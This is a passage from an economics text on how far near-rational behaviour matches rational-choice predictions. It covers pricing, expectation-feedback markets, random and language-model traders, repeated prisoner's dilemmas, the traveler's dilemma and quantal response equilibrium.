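If profit falls steeply as the price moves away from its best level, a firm that earns almost the maximum profit must be charging almost the best price. Suppose a firm would lose 20% of its sales if it raised its price by 1%, because its customers switch readily. If each unit costs $19 to make, the best price is $20. Charging 5% less would leave the firm with no profit, whereas the same mistake would reduce the car park owner's profit by only 0.25%.

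Even so, close competition undermines Akerlof and Yellen's result less than one might expect. In the example where half the firms ignore a 5% rise in the money supply, raising η from 3 to 20 increases those firms' loss from 0.08% of profit to about 0.45%. A pricing error of a given size loses a firm much more profit when η is 20, but the maximizing firms raise their prices by only 0.4%, so the firms that keep their old prices make a smaller error.

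With an elasticity of 1 and a tolerated loss of 1%, under Chetty's formula the number of people who buy an indivisible good can differ from the best number by only 1%, compared with 14% for the quantity of a good they can buy in any amount. Most people would lose a lot by making the wrong choice about whether to buy the indivisible good, so only those who are nearly indifferent can choose wrongly and lose little.

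An American tax credit for low-paid workers illustrates the difference. When the government expanded it in the 1990s, someone undecided about taking a job that paid $5,000 a year stood to gain roughly $1,000 by taking it. Someone already earning $5,000 got the extra credit without doing anything, and could gain only about $50 more by changing her hours. Studies found that the expansion drew many people into work but hardly changed the hours of those who already had jobs.

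The sharpest peaks occur where a payoff suddenly drops. At most of the incomes where the American tax rate rises, a worker gains less than 1% of her net earnings by stopping there, and wage earners don't cluster at these points, although the standard model predicts that they will. But if earning one more dollar costs her $3,000 in health benefits, she has to be willing to lose about that much to ignore the limit. Chetty notes that such income limits, including the one for the public health insurance programme Medicaid, lead people to work much less. An economist who knows only that a worker won't give up $3,000 can predict that she will stay under the limit, but not how far under it.

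## Markets of imperfect forecasters and random traders

In many markets, the price depends on what traders expect it to be, so one trader's mistake shifts the price that the others are trying to predict. By contrast, a worker who ignores a change in her tax rate has little effect on anyone else's choices. Economists call the effect of expectations on prices feedback. It is positive if higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy shares because they expect them to go up, and negative if higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect wheat to be expensive plant more of it.

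A simple rule covers both kinds. If *F* is the traders' average forecast, the price is

*p* = 60 + *b*(*F* − 60)

where *b* is above zero for positive feedback and below zero for negative feedback. If all the traders forecast $60, the price is $60 and they are all right. An economist who assumes that traders make no systematic errors therefore predicts $60. Suppose instead that the average forecast is too high by *d*, so that *F* = *p* + *d*. Putting this into the rule and solving for the price gives

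*p* − 60 = *bd*/(1 − *b*)

When *b* is 0.95, the price is off by 19*d*, so traders who forecast $1 too high keep the price at $79. When *b* is −0.95, the price is off by about −0.49*d*, and the same mistake gives a price of $59.51.

Simon's principle of continuity holds in both markets, since the error in the price approaches zero as *d* does. But the sensitivity is about forty times as high in the first market, and the sensitivity there would be 99 if *b* were 0.99. At *b* = 1 the price equals the average forecast, so traders would be correct if they all expected $200 or if they all expected $60. An economist then can't infer anything about the price from the assumption that traders make no errors.

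Only the average forecast enters the rule, so individual errors do no harm if they cancel. The rule doesn't tell us whether they will.

### Paying people to forecast

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compared the two kinds of market in a laboratory. The researchers ran the experiment in Amsterdam in 2003, dividing 78 people, mostly students, into thirteen markets of six. Seven markets had positive feedback, with *b* equal to 20/21 (about 0.95), and six had negative feedback, with *b* equal to −20/21. The computer added a small random shock to each price, typically about half a unit.

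In each of 50 periods, participants forecast the next price. They could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the price rule or anyone else's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro. Pay fell with the square of the error, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing.

With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first and then settled close to 60, in most markets well before the tenth period. With positive feedback, participants agreed with one another almost immediately, but on the wrong price. The price moved in slow waves around 60, and in two markets it stayed mostly above 60. Even so, nearly everyone in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004).

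The pay formula shows how this is possible. Suppose the last price was 80 and all six people forecast 80 again. With positive feedback, the price is about 79 and each person earns 98% of the maximum, but with negative feedback the price is about 41 and they earn nothing. People who start by forecasting the last price will therefore keep doing so under positive feedback and quickly stop under negative feedback. Positive feedback magnifies a given error and also gives people little reason to stop making it.

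The errors did not cancel, either. Heemeijer and colleagues split the squared forecasting errors into a part from disagreement within the group and a part the whole group shared. The shared part averaged over 60% of the total in both kinds of market. Some of it came from random shocks that nobody could foresee. But six people who look at the same chart and reason in similar ways also tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never communicate.

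### A few naive traders among rational ones

In a real market, some traders are more sophisticated than others. In the 1980s, the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed that how much damage a few naive traders do, and whether the sophisticated ones correct it, depend on whether the sophisticated traders gain by imitating the naive ones or by doing the opposite.

To illustrate their argument with our price rule, suppose that some of six forecasters always forecast 80, while the rest know this and correctly forecast the resulting price.

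| Forecasters who say 80 | Price when *b* = 0.95 | Price when *b* = −0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.2 | 58.2 |
| Three | 78.1 | 53.6 |
| All six | 79.0 | 41.0 |

With positive feedback, a single naive forecaster raises the price by 15.2, which is 80% of the increase that six naive forecasters would cause. Most of this increase occurs because the other five forecasters, who are rational and paid for accuracy, forecast 75.2. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price would have risen by only 3.2. With negative feedback, the rational forecasters forecast below 60 and offset a little under half of the naive forecaster's effect.

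Economists call actions strategic complements if each person's best action moves in the same direction as other people's actions, and strategic substitutes if it moves in the opposite direction. Prices were complements in Akerlof and Yellen's economy, so when a few firms kept their old prices, the firms that maximized profit changed theirs less than they otherwise would have.

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008), Fehr and Tyran tested the theory with 76 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four for 30 periods. In each period they chose a price from 1 to 30 and wrote down the average price they expected the others to charge. After 15 periods, the experimenters announced that they had halved the money supply and handed out new payoff tables. This lowered the equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. The students could all have moved to the new equilibrium at once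 without losing anything.

Prices were complements in ten groups and substitutes in nine. Fehr and Tyran kept everything else about the incentives the same, including the equilibrium and the cost of a given mistake. In the first period after the announcement, the average price was 6.6 above the new equilibrium with complements and 1.2 below it with substitutes. The groups with substitutes had fully adjusted by about the second period, but those with complements took about twelve periods.

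The students in both treatments chose nearly the best price given what they expected the others to do. But in that first period, their expectations of the others' prices were on average 8.0 too high with complements and 0.9 too high with substitutes. According to Fehr and Tyran, prices adjusted slowly because students tended to stay near the old price they were used to, and because some judged their income by its face value and so disliked a general fall in prices.

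Haltiwanger and Waldman took the share of naive people as given. In the experiment, that share depended on the market. After the shock, 49% of the students had rational expectations when prices were substitutes, compared with 26% when they were complements. Fehr and Tyran's explanation is that naive expectations are further from the truth with substitutes, so people notice the error more easily and lose more by making it. This makes Simon's principle harder to apply, because an economist who measures how rational people are in one market can't assume that the same people will be as rational in another.

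Part of the difference may have come from how the experimenters presented the payoffs. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) reports that changing which numbers stood out in the students' tables reduced the difference in initial adjustment between the two treatments by 59%. The remaining difference seems to arise because fewer strategies look sensible to people under substitutes.

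### Buyers who choose at random

In the cases so far, people have been nearly rational, but prices have sometimes been far from what the theory predicts. A theory's predictions can also hold when people are far from rational. Becker showed in 1962 that irrational buyers, including those who choose at random, tend to buy less of a good when its price rises.

Suppose that each of a thousand people has $20 a week to spend on coffee and cake, and splits it at random, with every split equally likely. When coffee costs $2 a cup, each person buys between zero and ten cups, five on average. When it costs $4, each buys between zero and five cups, 2.5 on average. About a quarter of them buy more coffee in the week after the price doubles than in the week before, which makes no sense as a response to the price. But total sales fall from about 5,000 cups to about 2,500 because the same money buys less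 coffee.

A thousand careful maximizers who like coffee and cake equally, and always spend $10 on each, would produce the same sales figures. Simon used Becker's result against Friedman and gave other examples of patterns that don't require maximization. One is that top executives' pay rises with the size of the company. Economists could derive this from profit maximization only with special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed, whereas Simon derived it from a custom of paying managers a fixed multiple of what their immediate subordinates earn. He believed nobody had found a pattern in aggregate data that couldn't be explained without maximization, though he admitted that establishing this would take a much longer review.

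Data that fit both theories don't count against maximization, but they do mean that we can't rely on its other predictions just because it predicts demand well. Random buyers and maximizers produce the same sales figures, yet a coffee tax would affect their welfare differently. An economist could use the maximizers' purchases to estimate how much the tax hurts them, but couldn't do the same for the random buyers, because their purchases don't reveal what they prefer.

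### Traders who bid at random

Thirty years after Becker's article, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) applied the idea to a whole market. The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out rising bids, sellers call out falling offers, and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. Stock exchanges use versions of it. The economist Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that people in such a market soon trade close to the competitive price, at which the number of buyers willing to buy equals the number of sellers willing to sell. They do so even though each person knows only what the good is worth to him or what it costs him.

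Gode and Sunder replaced the people with programs that picked prices at random between 1 and 200. They measured efficiency, the share of the maximum possible gains from trade that the market achieved. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, the random traders reached about 90%. When the experimenters stopped the programs from buying above their value or selling below their cost, efficiency rose to nearly 99%, about the same as for business students in the same markets.

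If a buyer values a good at $100 and it costs the seller $60, they gain $40 between them whether the price is $61 or $99. The price only determines how they divide it. As long as nobody trades at a loss, the market can waste gains only if a profitable trade doesn't happen or the wrong people trade. The second mistake often wastes little. For example, if the competitive price is $80 and a buyer who values the good at $78 gets it instead of one who values it at $82, the loss is only $4.

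A program that never accepts a loss also meets one of the conditions of rational choice, so these traders are less irrational than the name "zero intelligence" suggests. Over several days of trading, the human traders' profits tended to get closer to what the theory predicts for each of them, while the random traders' profits did not.

Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found a more serious limit. Gode and Sunder's supply and demand curves were roughly mirror images. When the curves have different shapes, the average price among random traders can differ greatly from the competitive price, by a predictable amount.

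Suppose, as an extreme case, that eleven sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of $50, and ten buyers each value a unit at $150. The competitive price is $50, because one seller will be left without a buyer and would undercut any higher price. If the traders instead choose prices at random but never accept a loss, sellers ask between $50 and $200 and buyers bid between nothing and $150. They trade at prices scattered between $50 and $150, with an average of about $100. Given enough time, all ten buyers get a unit and the market is perfectly efficient. The theory of rational traders therefore predicts the efficiency correctly, but the price it predicts is only about half the average price paid.

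Cliff and Bruten then gave each trading program a profit margin, which it adjusted in response to other traders' bids and offers. With this small amount of learning, the programs behaved like people in a wider range of markets, including some where random traders never reached the competitive price.

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) argue in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* that false assumptions about people's psychology do no harm if a result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a modeller replaces those assumptions with others. Gode and Sunder's experiment tests whether efficiency is robust in this way, and Cliff and Bruten's tests whether price is. Friedman was therefore right that a very false assumption can give a good prediction. But a modeller has to test a different assumption to find out which predictions are safe, and Friedman's method checks only the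 original theory's predictions.

Simon's principle concerns only what happens when assumptions are nearly true, so these markets don't contradict it. The principle allows that a prediction can also be right when its assumptions are not nearly true.

### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently repeated many of these experiments with large language models. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) put groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents into Heemeijer and colleagues' markets. With negative feedback, the price settled near 60 after 10 to 15 periods among GPT-4 agents and after about 25 among GPT-3.5 agents. With positive feedback, the price settled slightly above 60 among GPT-4 agents but rose and fell in long waves among GPT-3.5 agents.

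Like people, both models followed trends only when feedback was positive. In those markets, human participants expected on average that about two thirds of the latest price change would repeat, and GPT-4's figure was similar. But the models' behaviour depended heavily on how much of their own earlier reasoning they could see, a setting with no clear human counterpart. When GPT-4 could see only its most recent piece of reasoning instead of the last three, its markets failed to converge under either kind of feedback, even though it still had the full list of past prices.

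Some early results suggested that language models would make markets more stable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that most models traded near an asset's fundamental value, the value justified by its future payments, and produced weaker bubbles than people do. Later results are more mixed. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that their AI traders predicted that recent price changes would continue, and that changing the instructions could make bubbles much larger or smaller.

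In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a market with positive feedback where the fundamental value was again 60. Forecasters had to predict two periods ahead and could enter forecasts as high as 1,000. In an earlier version with people, five of six groups produced bubbles. When all six agents used the same model, five of the models produced bubbles at least sometimes. Three others stayed at or very near 60, including Gemini 3 Flash, which forecast exactly 60 every time.

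Gemini 3 Flash soon stopped forecasting 60 when Saxena and colleagues put it in a market with five trend-following agents, although a test like the one above might suggest that it is a nearly perfect example of the rational forecaster in economic theory. It began to predict what the others would forecast and followed the trend as well. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and it made the market calmer.

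This is what we would expect from Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory. When feedback is positive, a forecaster has to go along with the crowd to be right, so the switch was sensible. Neither model became a perfect forecaster, though. Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of about 535 of a possible 1,300 points per period, and GPT-5 Mini about 320.

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models, only two of which reliably produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after a long quiet period, which testing each model separately would not have revealed.

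Language models do surprisingly badly in double auctions. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated one of Smith's experiments with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, running the market ten times with each of three models. The competitive price was $2.00, and by the fifth round Smith's human traders were trading at an average of $2.03, with little variation. Averaged across the ten runs, efficiency over the five rounds ranged from 36% to 67% for GPT-5.4 and from 58% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, improving from 79% to 91%.

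All of these figures are below the 99% that Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved, although the markets and time limits differed. Struski and colleagues attribute this to haggling. The agents usually improved on the best bid or offer by a single cent, and the GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused to trade until the gap between the two sides had almost closed. Each round ended after at most 300 turns, with many profitable trades still not made. A random trader is less likely to get stuck because it often bids above the lowest offer or offers below the highest bid. An agent that tries to get the best possible price on every trade can therefore leave everyone, including itself, with less than if it had chosen its prices at random.

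Market rules also make a large difference to how much traders gain. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports experiments in which the same language-model agents traded under five sets of rules. They achieved 71.5% of the possible gains in double auctions and 56.4% when they bargained in pairs. They did best in call markets, which collect all bids and offers before any trade, achieving 88.6%.

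## Games in which players are almost certainly rational

With positive feedback, one naive forecaster in a group of six moved the price most of the way to his own forecast. In some games, the standard prediction can fail even when every player is perfectly rational, if one of them thinks there is a small chance that another isn't.

### Defecting from the first round to the last

The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times. In each round, Ruth and Carl separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns $1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $2 and the other loses $1. A player therefore earns $1 more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does.

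Suppose Ruth and Carl play 100 rounds. In the last round, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. In round 99, they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round, and it would apply equally to a game of a million rounds. It leaves Ruth and Carl with nothing, although they could have earned $100 each.

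The argument requires both players to be rational and to have the right beliefs about each other. In round 98, for example, Carl has to be sure that Ruth will expect him to defect in round 100. Longer games require longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. Economists therefore assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

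People who play the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma in experiments usually cooperate for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this while keeping the players rational, by changing only what one player believes about the other.

### A one per cent doubt

Suppose Carl thinks there is a 1% chance that Ruth can only play tit-for-tat and a 99% chance that she is as rational as he is. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. With the payoffs above, Kreps and colleagues' argument goes as follows.

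1. If it ever becomes common knowledge that Ruth is rational, backward induction applies to the rest of the game and both players earn nothing more. Ruth gives herself away if she defects just after Carl has cooperated, because a tit-for-tat player never does that.
2. Carl can find out cheaply what Ruth is. He can cooperate until she defects and then defect for good. Against tit-for-tat this earns him $1 a round, and against a rational Ruth it loses him at most $1 in total. With *n* rounds left, he can therefore expect at least 0.01*n* − 1 dollars, or about a dollar less if he has just defected and has to win back her cooperation.
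3. Someone who plays tit-for-tat never falls more than $3 behind the other player. A rational Ruth who imitates it can therefore expect at least 0.01(*n* − 1) − 5 dollars.
4. Suppose Carl has just cooperated and Ruth is thinking of defecting. She would get at most $2 now and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she loses at most $1 now and can then expect at least 0.01(*n* − 2) − 5 dollars. Cooperating is better whenever more than 802 rounds are left.
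5. Until then, a rational Ruth acts exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Carl learns nothing and still puts the chance at 1%. Each time he defects during this period he loses $1, because she retaliates.

In some equilibria Carl still defects now and then, but doing so often would leave him worse off. Kreps and colleagues' formulas imply that somebody defects in at most about 2,600 rounds, whether the game lasts ten thousand rounds or a million. In the equilibria that are best for the players, nobody defects until about 800 rounds are left. In a game of a million rounds, Ruth and Carl then cooperate more than 99.9% of the time.

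The true number of rounds with defection is probably much smaller. Kreps and colleagues noted that their bounds are loose. If Carl were certain that Ruth plays tit-for-tat, the same formula would allow defection in the last 11 rounds, though he would defect only in the last one.

Ruth and Carl can cooperate even if Ruth isn't a tit-for-tat player and Carl doesn't suspect her of being one. Suppose that she is rational and he knows it, but she isn't sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him. Carl isn't fooled, but he earns more by acting as if he were. An economist who interviewed them would find that both are rational and that each knows the other is, but would be wrong to predict that they defect. To measure how far these players are from the theory's assumptions, the economist would also have to ask what each believes about the other's beliefs.

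The size of the doubt is also not enough to predict how the players will act. Kreps and colleagues considered players who might enjoy mutual cooperation so much that they wouldn't want to exploit it. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other is like this, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also defect throughout. If only one has this doubt, both defect throughout. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to allow cooperation.

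### Continuity for each length but not for all lengths

Whether this is a counterexample to Simon's principle depends on what we hold fixed. Let δ be the probability that Carl gives to tit-for-tat, and let *N* be the number of rounds. The old theory assumes that δ is zero and predicts that rational players never cooperate.

For any fixed *N*, the chance that two rational players cooperate goes to zero as δ does, so the old prediction is approximately true when δ is small enough. In a two-round game, a rational Ruth always defects, because nothing she does can stop Carl from defecting at the end. If Carl cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, he expects 3δ − (1 − δ) dollars. If he defects in both, he expects 2δ. Cooperating is better only if δ is more than one half, so a 1% doubt changes nothing. In longer games a smaller doubt can matter, but near the end Carl still cooperates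 only if he has come to think tit-for-tat fairly likely. If he starts with a doubt of one in a billion, he can come to think that only if a rational Ruth would almost certainly have defected by then.

If we instead fix δ, however small, and let *N* grow, the share of rounds in which the players cooperate approaches 100%, so the old prediction becomes about as wrong as possible.

For each game length *N*, a small enough δ makes the old theory nearly right, but the δ required shrinks as the game gets longer, and no single δ works for every length. The prediction is continuous for each *N* but not uniformly continuous across all *N*. Simon's principle is true of a 100-round game, but it is false if we take it to mean that people who are rational enough will behave as the theory predicts in games of any length.

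The heated building had the same property, because any leak between its wings eventually mattered. The useful measure of distance from the ideal was the leak multiplied by the time, and for these games it is something like the doubt multiplied by the number of rounds. With our payoffs, the players must cooperate most of the time once *N*δ is far above 8. A doubt of one in a thousand is far more than enough for this in a game of a million rounds, though it is tiny in a ten-round game.

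### Players who settle for almost the best

The economist Roy Radner had already found another way for a long game to support cooperation. In his 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, firms compete in the same market for a known number of periods, and each accepts a nearly best reply to its rivals. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, they can keep prices high together for much of that time.

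Suppose Ruth and Carl each plan to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect for good. Over 100 rounds, each earns $100. Carl's best reply to Ruth's plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns him $101. By cooperating to the end, he gives up $1, an average of one cent per round. If both players tolerate losses of that size, neither has a reason to change plans.

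If we measure the tolerated loss per round, the result resembles that of Kreps and colleagues. With 100 rounds, a tolerance of less than a cent per round rules out any cooperation, at least if the players don't randomize. But any fixed tolerance above zero allows full cooperation in a long enough game, since the loss per round is only 1/*N* dollars.

Measuring the loss over the whole game gives a different answer. In the last round in which anyone cooperates, a player who cooperates could earn at least $1 more by defecting from then on. So if players tolerate a total loss of less than $1 and don't randomize, they defect in every round, however long the game is. Whether continuity is uniform therefore depends on how we measure the distance from perfect rationality. The total loss is the better measure for predicting whether players will cooperate, but someone deciding whether to bother with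 a calculation may well care about the loss as a share of what she earns.

Radner's result is also weaker in that his players can cooperate but can also defect throughout, since always defecting is still an exact equilibrium. When Carl suspects tit-for-tat and the game is long, defecting throughout is no longer an equilibrium.

### What people do in long games

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In the earlier experiments, people cooperated more in longer games. When a game had only two rounds, almost nobody cooperated in the first. As people gained experience of games with eight or ten rounds, they became more likely to cooperate in the first round, though in most experiments they learned to defect in the last.

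An obvious explanation is that people can't reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues found a better one. With the payoffs above, suppose Carl has to choose between always defecting and cooperating until his partner defects. If a fraction *p* of partners are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect, cooperating is better when

*p* > 1/(*N* − 1)

In a ten-round game, a perfectly rational player needs one partner in nine to be a conditional cooperator for cooperation to be worthwhile. In a 100-round game, he needs only one in 99, so even he has more reason to cooperate in longer games. To test whether length also affects cooperation in other ways, Embrey and colleagues compared games of different lengths whose payoffs made cooperation equally attractive by this measure. People cooperated in the first round at similar rates in both.

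With practice, most people settled on cooperating until some chosen round and defecting from then on. After that, they began to defect earlier and earlier, as backward induction suggests. But this happened so slowly that Embrey and colleagues had to use simulations to estimate where it would end, and in some games a fair amount of cooperation remained.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays, with changing anonymous partners and payoffs equivalent to Ruth and Carl's. On the first day, over 80% cooperated in the first round. People defected earlier and earlier for about a week, but then this trend stopped. By that time, 58 players were behaving much as Kreps and colleagues' rational players would, cooperating at first and defecting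 near the end. The other 36 almost never defected first, even though this earned them considerably less.

These results support the idea that selfish players cooperate because some of their partners might be conditional cooperators. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had tested this idea directly and also found that it predicted behaviour well. But we can learn little from the results about tiny doubts. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, nearly 40% of the players were conditional cooperators, so a player who expected to meet one was right about the other players. Under Kreps and colleagues' bound, a rational player with a 40% doubt is guaranteed to imitate tit-for-tat only when more than 22 rounds are left, so the bound doesn't apply to a ten-round game. Nobody has shown that a 1% doubt keeps real people cooperating for thousands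 of rounds.

### Two travellers and a broken antique

A small doubt about the players' rationality matters in the prisoner's dilemma only if the game has many rounds, but in the traveler's dilemma it matters even in a single round. The economist Kaushik Basu invented the game and described it in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers, Lucy and Pete. The manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveler to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the numbers are the same, he pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, he pays the lower amount plus $2 to the traveler who wrote it, and the lower amount minus $2 to the other.

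If both claim $100, Lucy can do better by claiming $99, which pays her $101. But then Pete should claim $98, and so on down to $2, where neither can go any lower. Both claiming $2 is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

Suppose, however, that Lucy thinks there is a 5% chance that Pete will pick a number at random, and that otherwise he will claim $2. If she claims $2, she can expect $2.10 on average. If she claims $96, she will usually get nothing, but she can expect $2.45 on average because a random number is often high. The high claim becomes better once the chance of a random pick is a little over 4%. If Pete can work out that Lucy will reason like this, he should raise his claim too.

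The size of the penalty doesn't affect the equilibrium, as long as it is more than the smallest amount by which one claim can undercut another. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt ran an experiment in 1999 to test whether it affects what people claim, which Holt describes in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Claims had to be between 80 and 200 cents. Groups of 10 to 12 people played ten rounds, with new random partners each time, and the penalty equaled the reward. The theory predicts a claim of 80 in every treatment.

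The table compares the results with a calculation like Lucy's. The calculation assumes that the other player picks a claim at random with some probability and otherwise claims 80 cents. The second column shows how large that probability must be before 80 cents is no longer the best claim.

| Penalty | Chance of a random claim needed | Average claims in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 9% | About 180 at first, then slightly higher |
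| 10 cents | 19% | About 180 at first, then slightly higher |
| 20 cents | 43% | Mostly between 100 and 150 |
| 25 cents | 55% | Mostly between 100 and 150 |
| 50 cents | 97% | Above 120 at first, falling close to 80 |
| 80 cents | No chance is large enough | About 120 at first, falling close to 80 |

The theory predicted well when the penalty was 50 or 80 cents but was wrong by a dollar or more when it was 5 or 10 cents. The participants were presumably about equally rational in every treatment, but the prediction required more rationality when the penalty was small. With an 80-cent penalty, claiming 80 cents is the best reply even to someone who always picks at random, so a player can reach the right answer without assuming that the other player is rational.

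Goeree and Holt found a similar contrast in 2001 among people who played only once and could claim between 180 and 300 cents. About 80% of players made the lowest claim when the penalty was 180 cents, and about as many made the highest claim when it was 5 cents.

A player who always makes the equilibrium claim can earn much less than one who claims more. In one of Holt's classes, a pair of students faced claims of 195, 117, 117 and 100 cents in their first four rounds, with a penalty of 10 cents. Claiming 80 every time would have earned them 360 cents, and claiming 200 every time would have earned them 489. Holt also mentions a Nobel-winning economist who tried an online version against claims that law students had made earlier. He kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25% less than a law student who had faced the same opponents.

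### How noise feeds on itself

A player who makes mistakes need not pick completely at random. She may choose better claims more often than worse ones, and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. A common formula for this, the logit rule, gives option *i* the probability

*P*ᵢ = exp(π*ᵢ*/μ) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(π*ⱼ*/μ)

where π*ᵢ* is the average payoff she expects from option *i* and μ measures how noisy her choices are. If μ is 10 cents, she is about 2.7 times less likely to choose an option that pays 10 cents less. As μ approaches zero, she always chooses the best option.

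Holt works through an example with a penalty of 10 cents, a μ of 10 cents and thirteen possible claims, from 80 to 200 in steps of 10. A player who is sure that her partner will claim 80 can earn 80 by matching him or 70 by claiming anything higher. She therefore chooses 80 about 18% of the time and each of the twelve higher claims about 7% of the time. Her average claim is 133.

Now suppose that her partner expects her to choose this way. If he claims 80, he earns 88 cents on average, but if he claims 180 or 190, he earns 124. The high claims that were mistakes for her are therefore his best reply to her mistakes. When he also makes mistakes around this best reply, his average claim is 166. After a few more steps the average settles at 178, close to what people claimed in the experiment, where each player's noisy choices match what the other expects. The claims reinforce each other much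 as forecasts do in a market with positive feedback.

With a μ of 10 cents, the player who is sure that her partner will claim 80 picks a worse claim more than four times out of five, but this costs her only about 8 cents on average. With a μ of 1 cent, she chooses 80 more than 99.9% of the time, and the process stays at 80. So Simon's principle holds in this game too, but only at noise levels well below those of the people who played it.

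### A theory with the mistakes built in

The resting point of such a process is a quantal response equilibrium, which the political scientist Richard McKelvey and the economist Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In a Nash equilibrium, every player chooses the best reply to what the others actually do, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium every player replies noisily to the others' noisy choices. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress that the noise can push the whole distribution of choices far from the Nash prediction, as well as spread choices around it. As the noise disappears, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

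A theorist who builds people's errors into the model doesn't have to argue that the assumption of rationality is close enough to true for Nash's theory to work. She can estimate μ and calculate how far off the theory's predictions will be. Physicists do the same when they add air resistance to the law of falling bodies.

But physicists can measure air resistance without dropping the ball, whereas economists usually choose μ to fit the behaviour they are trying to explain. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that this can make the theory impossible to refute. We can think of the noise in a player's choices as random errors in how she values each option. If a theorist may choose any distribution of errors with an average of zero, she can match any behaviour in any game with finitely many options, even if the errors must be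 independent of one another.

Goeree and colleagues illustrate the trick with two options worth 1 and 2. Suppose a player always values the better option correctly, but overvalues the worse one by 2 90% of the time and undervalues it by 18 the other 10%. Her errors average zero, yet she picks the worse option 90% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses errors like these. In practice, economists assume that a player's errors for different options are independent and follow the same distribution. A player with two options can then never choose the worse one more than half the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey 2005) proposed making such restrictions part of the theory's definition. Haile and colleagues agree that these assumptions make the theory testable, but they object that we learn little from a good fit in a single game unless the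 assumptions rule out a lot, and how much they rule out differs from game to game.

Researchers can still choose among formulas, and a formula chosen after seeing the data deserves less credit than one chosen before. In the centipede game, two players alternate, each either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing, and backward induction implies that the first player takes it at once. In an experiment with four turns, only 7% did. The logit rule fits this game poorly because the stakes double at every turn, which makes its predicted choices much more precise late in the game than early on. In fact, a quarter of the players who reached the last turn still passed up the larger share. Goeree and colleagues therefore use a formula based on the ratios of payoffs. With a single noise level, it correctly predicts that players take more often as the game goes on, but it predicts a rate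 of 16% at the first turn, compared with the observed 7%.

The most convincing evidence comes from noise levels that economists estimated in one game and used to predict behavior in another. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt also ran an experiment in which two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sold one unit, and the other had to match that price and sold a fraction of a unit. The Nash equilibrium is a price of 60 whatever the fraction. With the noise level from the traveler's dilemma, quantal response equilibrium predicts an average price of 78 when the fraction is 0.2 and 128 when it is 0.8. The actual averages were about 69 and 121.

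Gibbard and Varian wanted this kind of derived standard. Someone who has measured the noise in one game can predict, before anyone plays the pricing game, that Nash's theory will do fairly well in one version of it and badly in the other. The standard may not carry over to very different games or people, because the participants in both experiments came from the same pool and both games reward a player for slightly undercutting the other player.

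Individual players may also differ in how noisy their choices are. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) reports a test of quantal response that does not assume a particular formula for the errors. It used games in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The test rejected the theory for the players as a group, but for more than half of the players, tested individually, it could not reject the theory.

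## Choices that almost satisfy the axioms of expected utility

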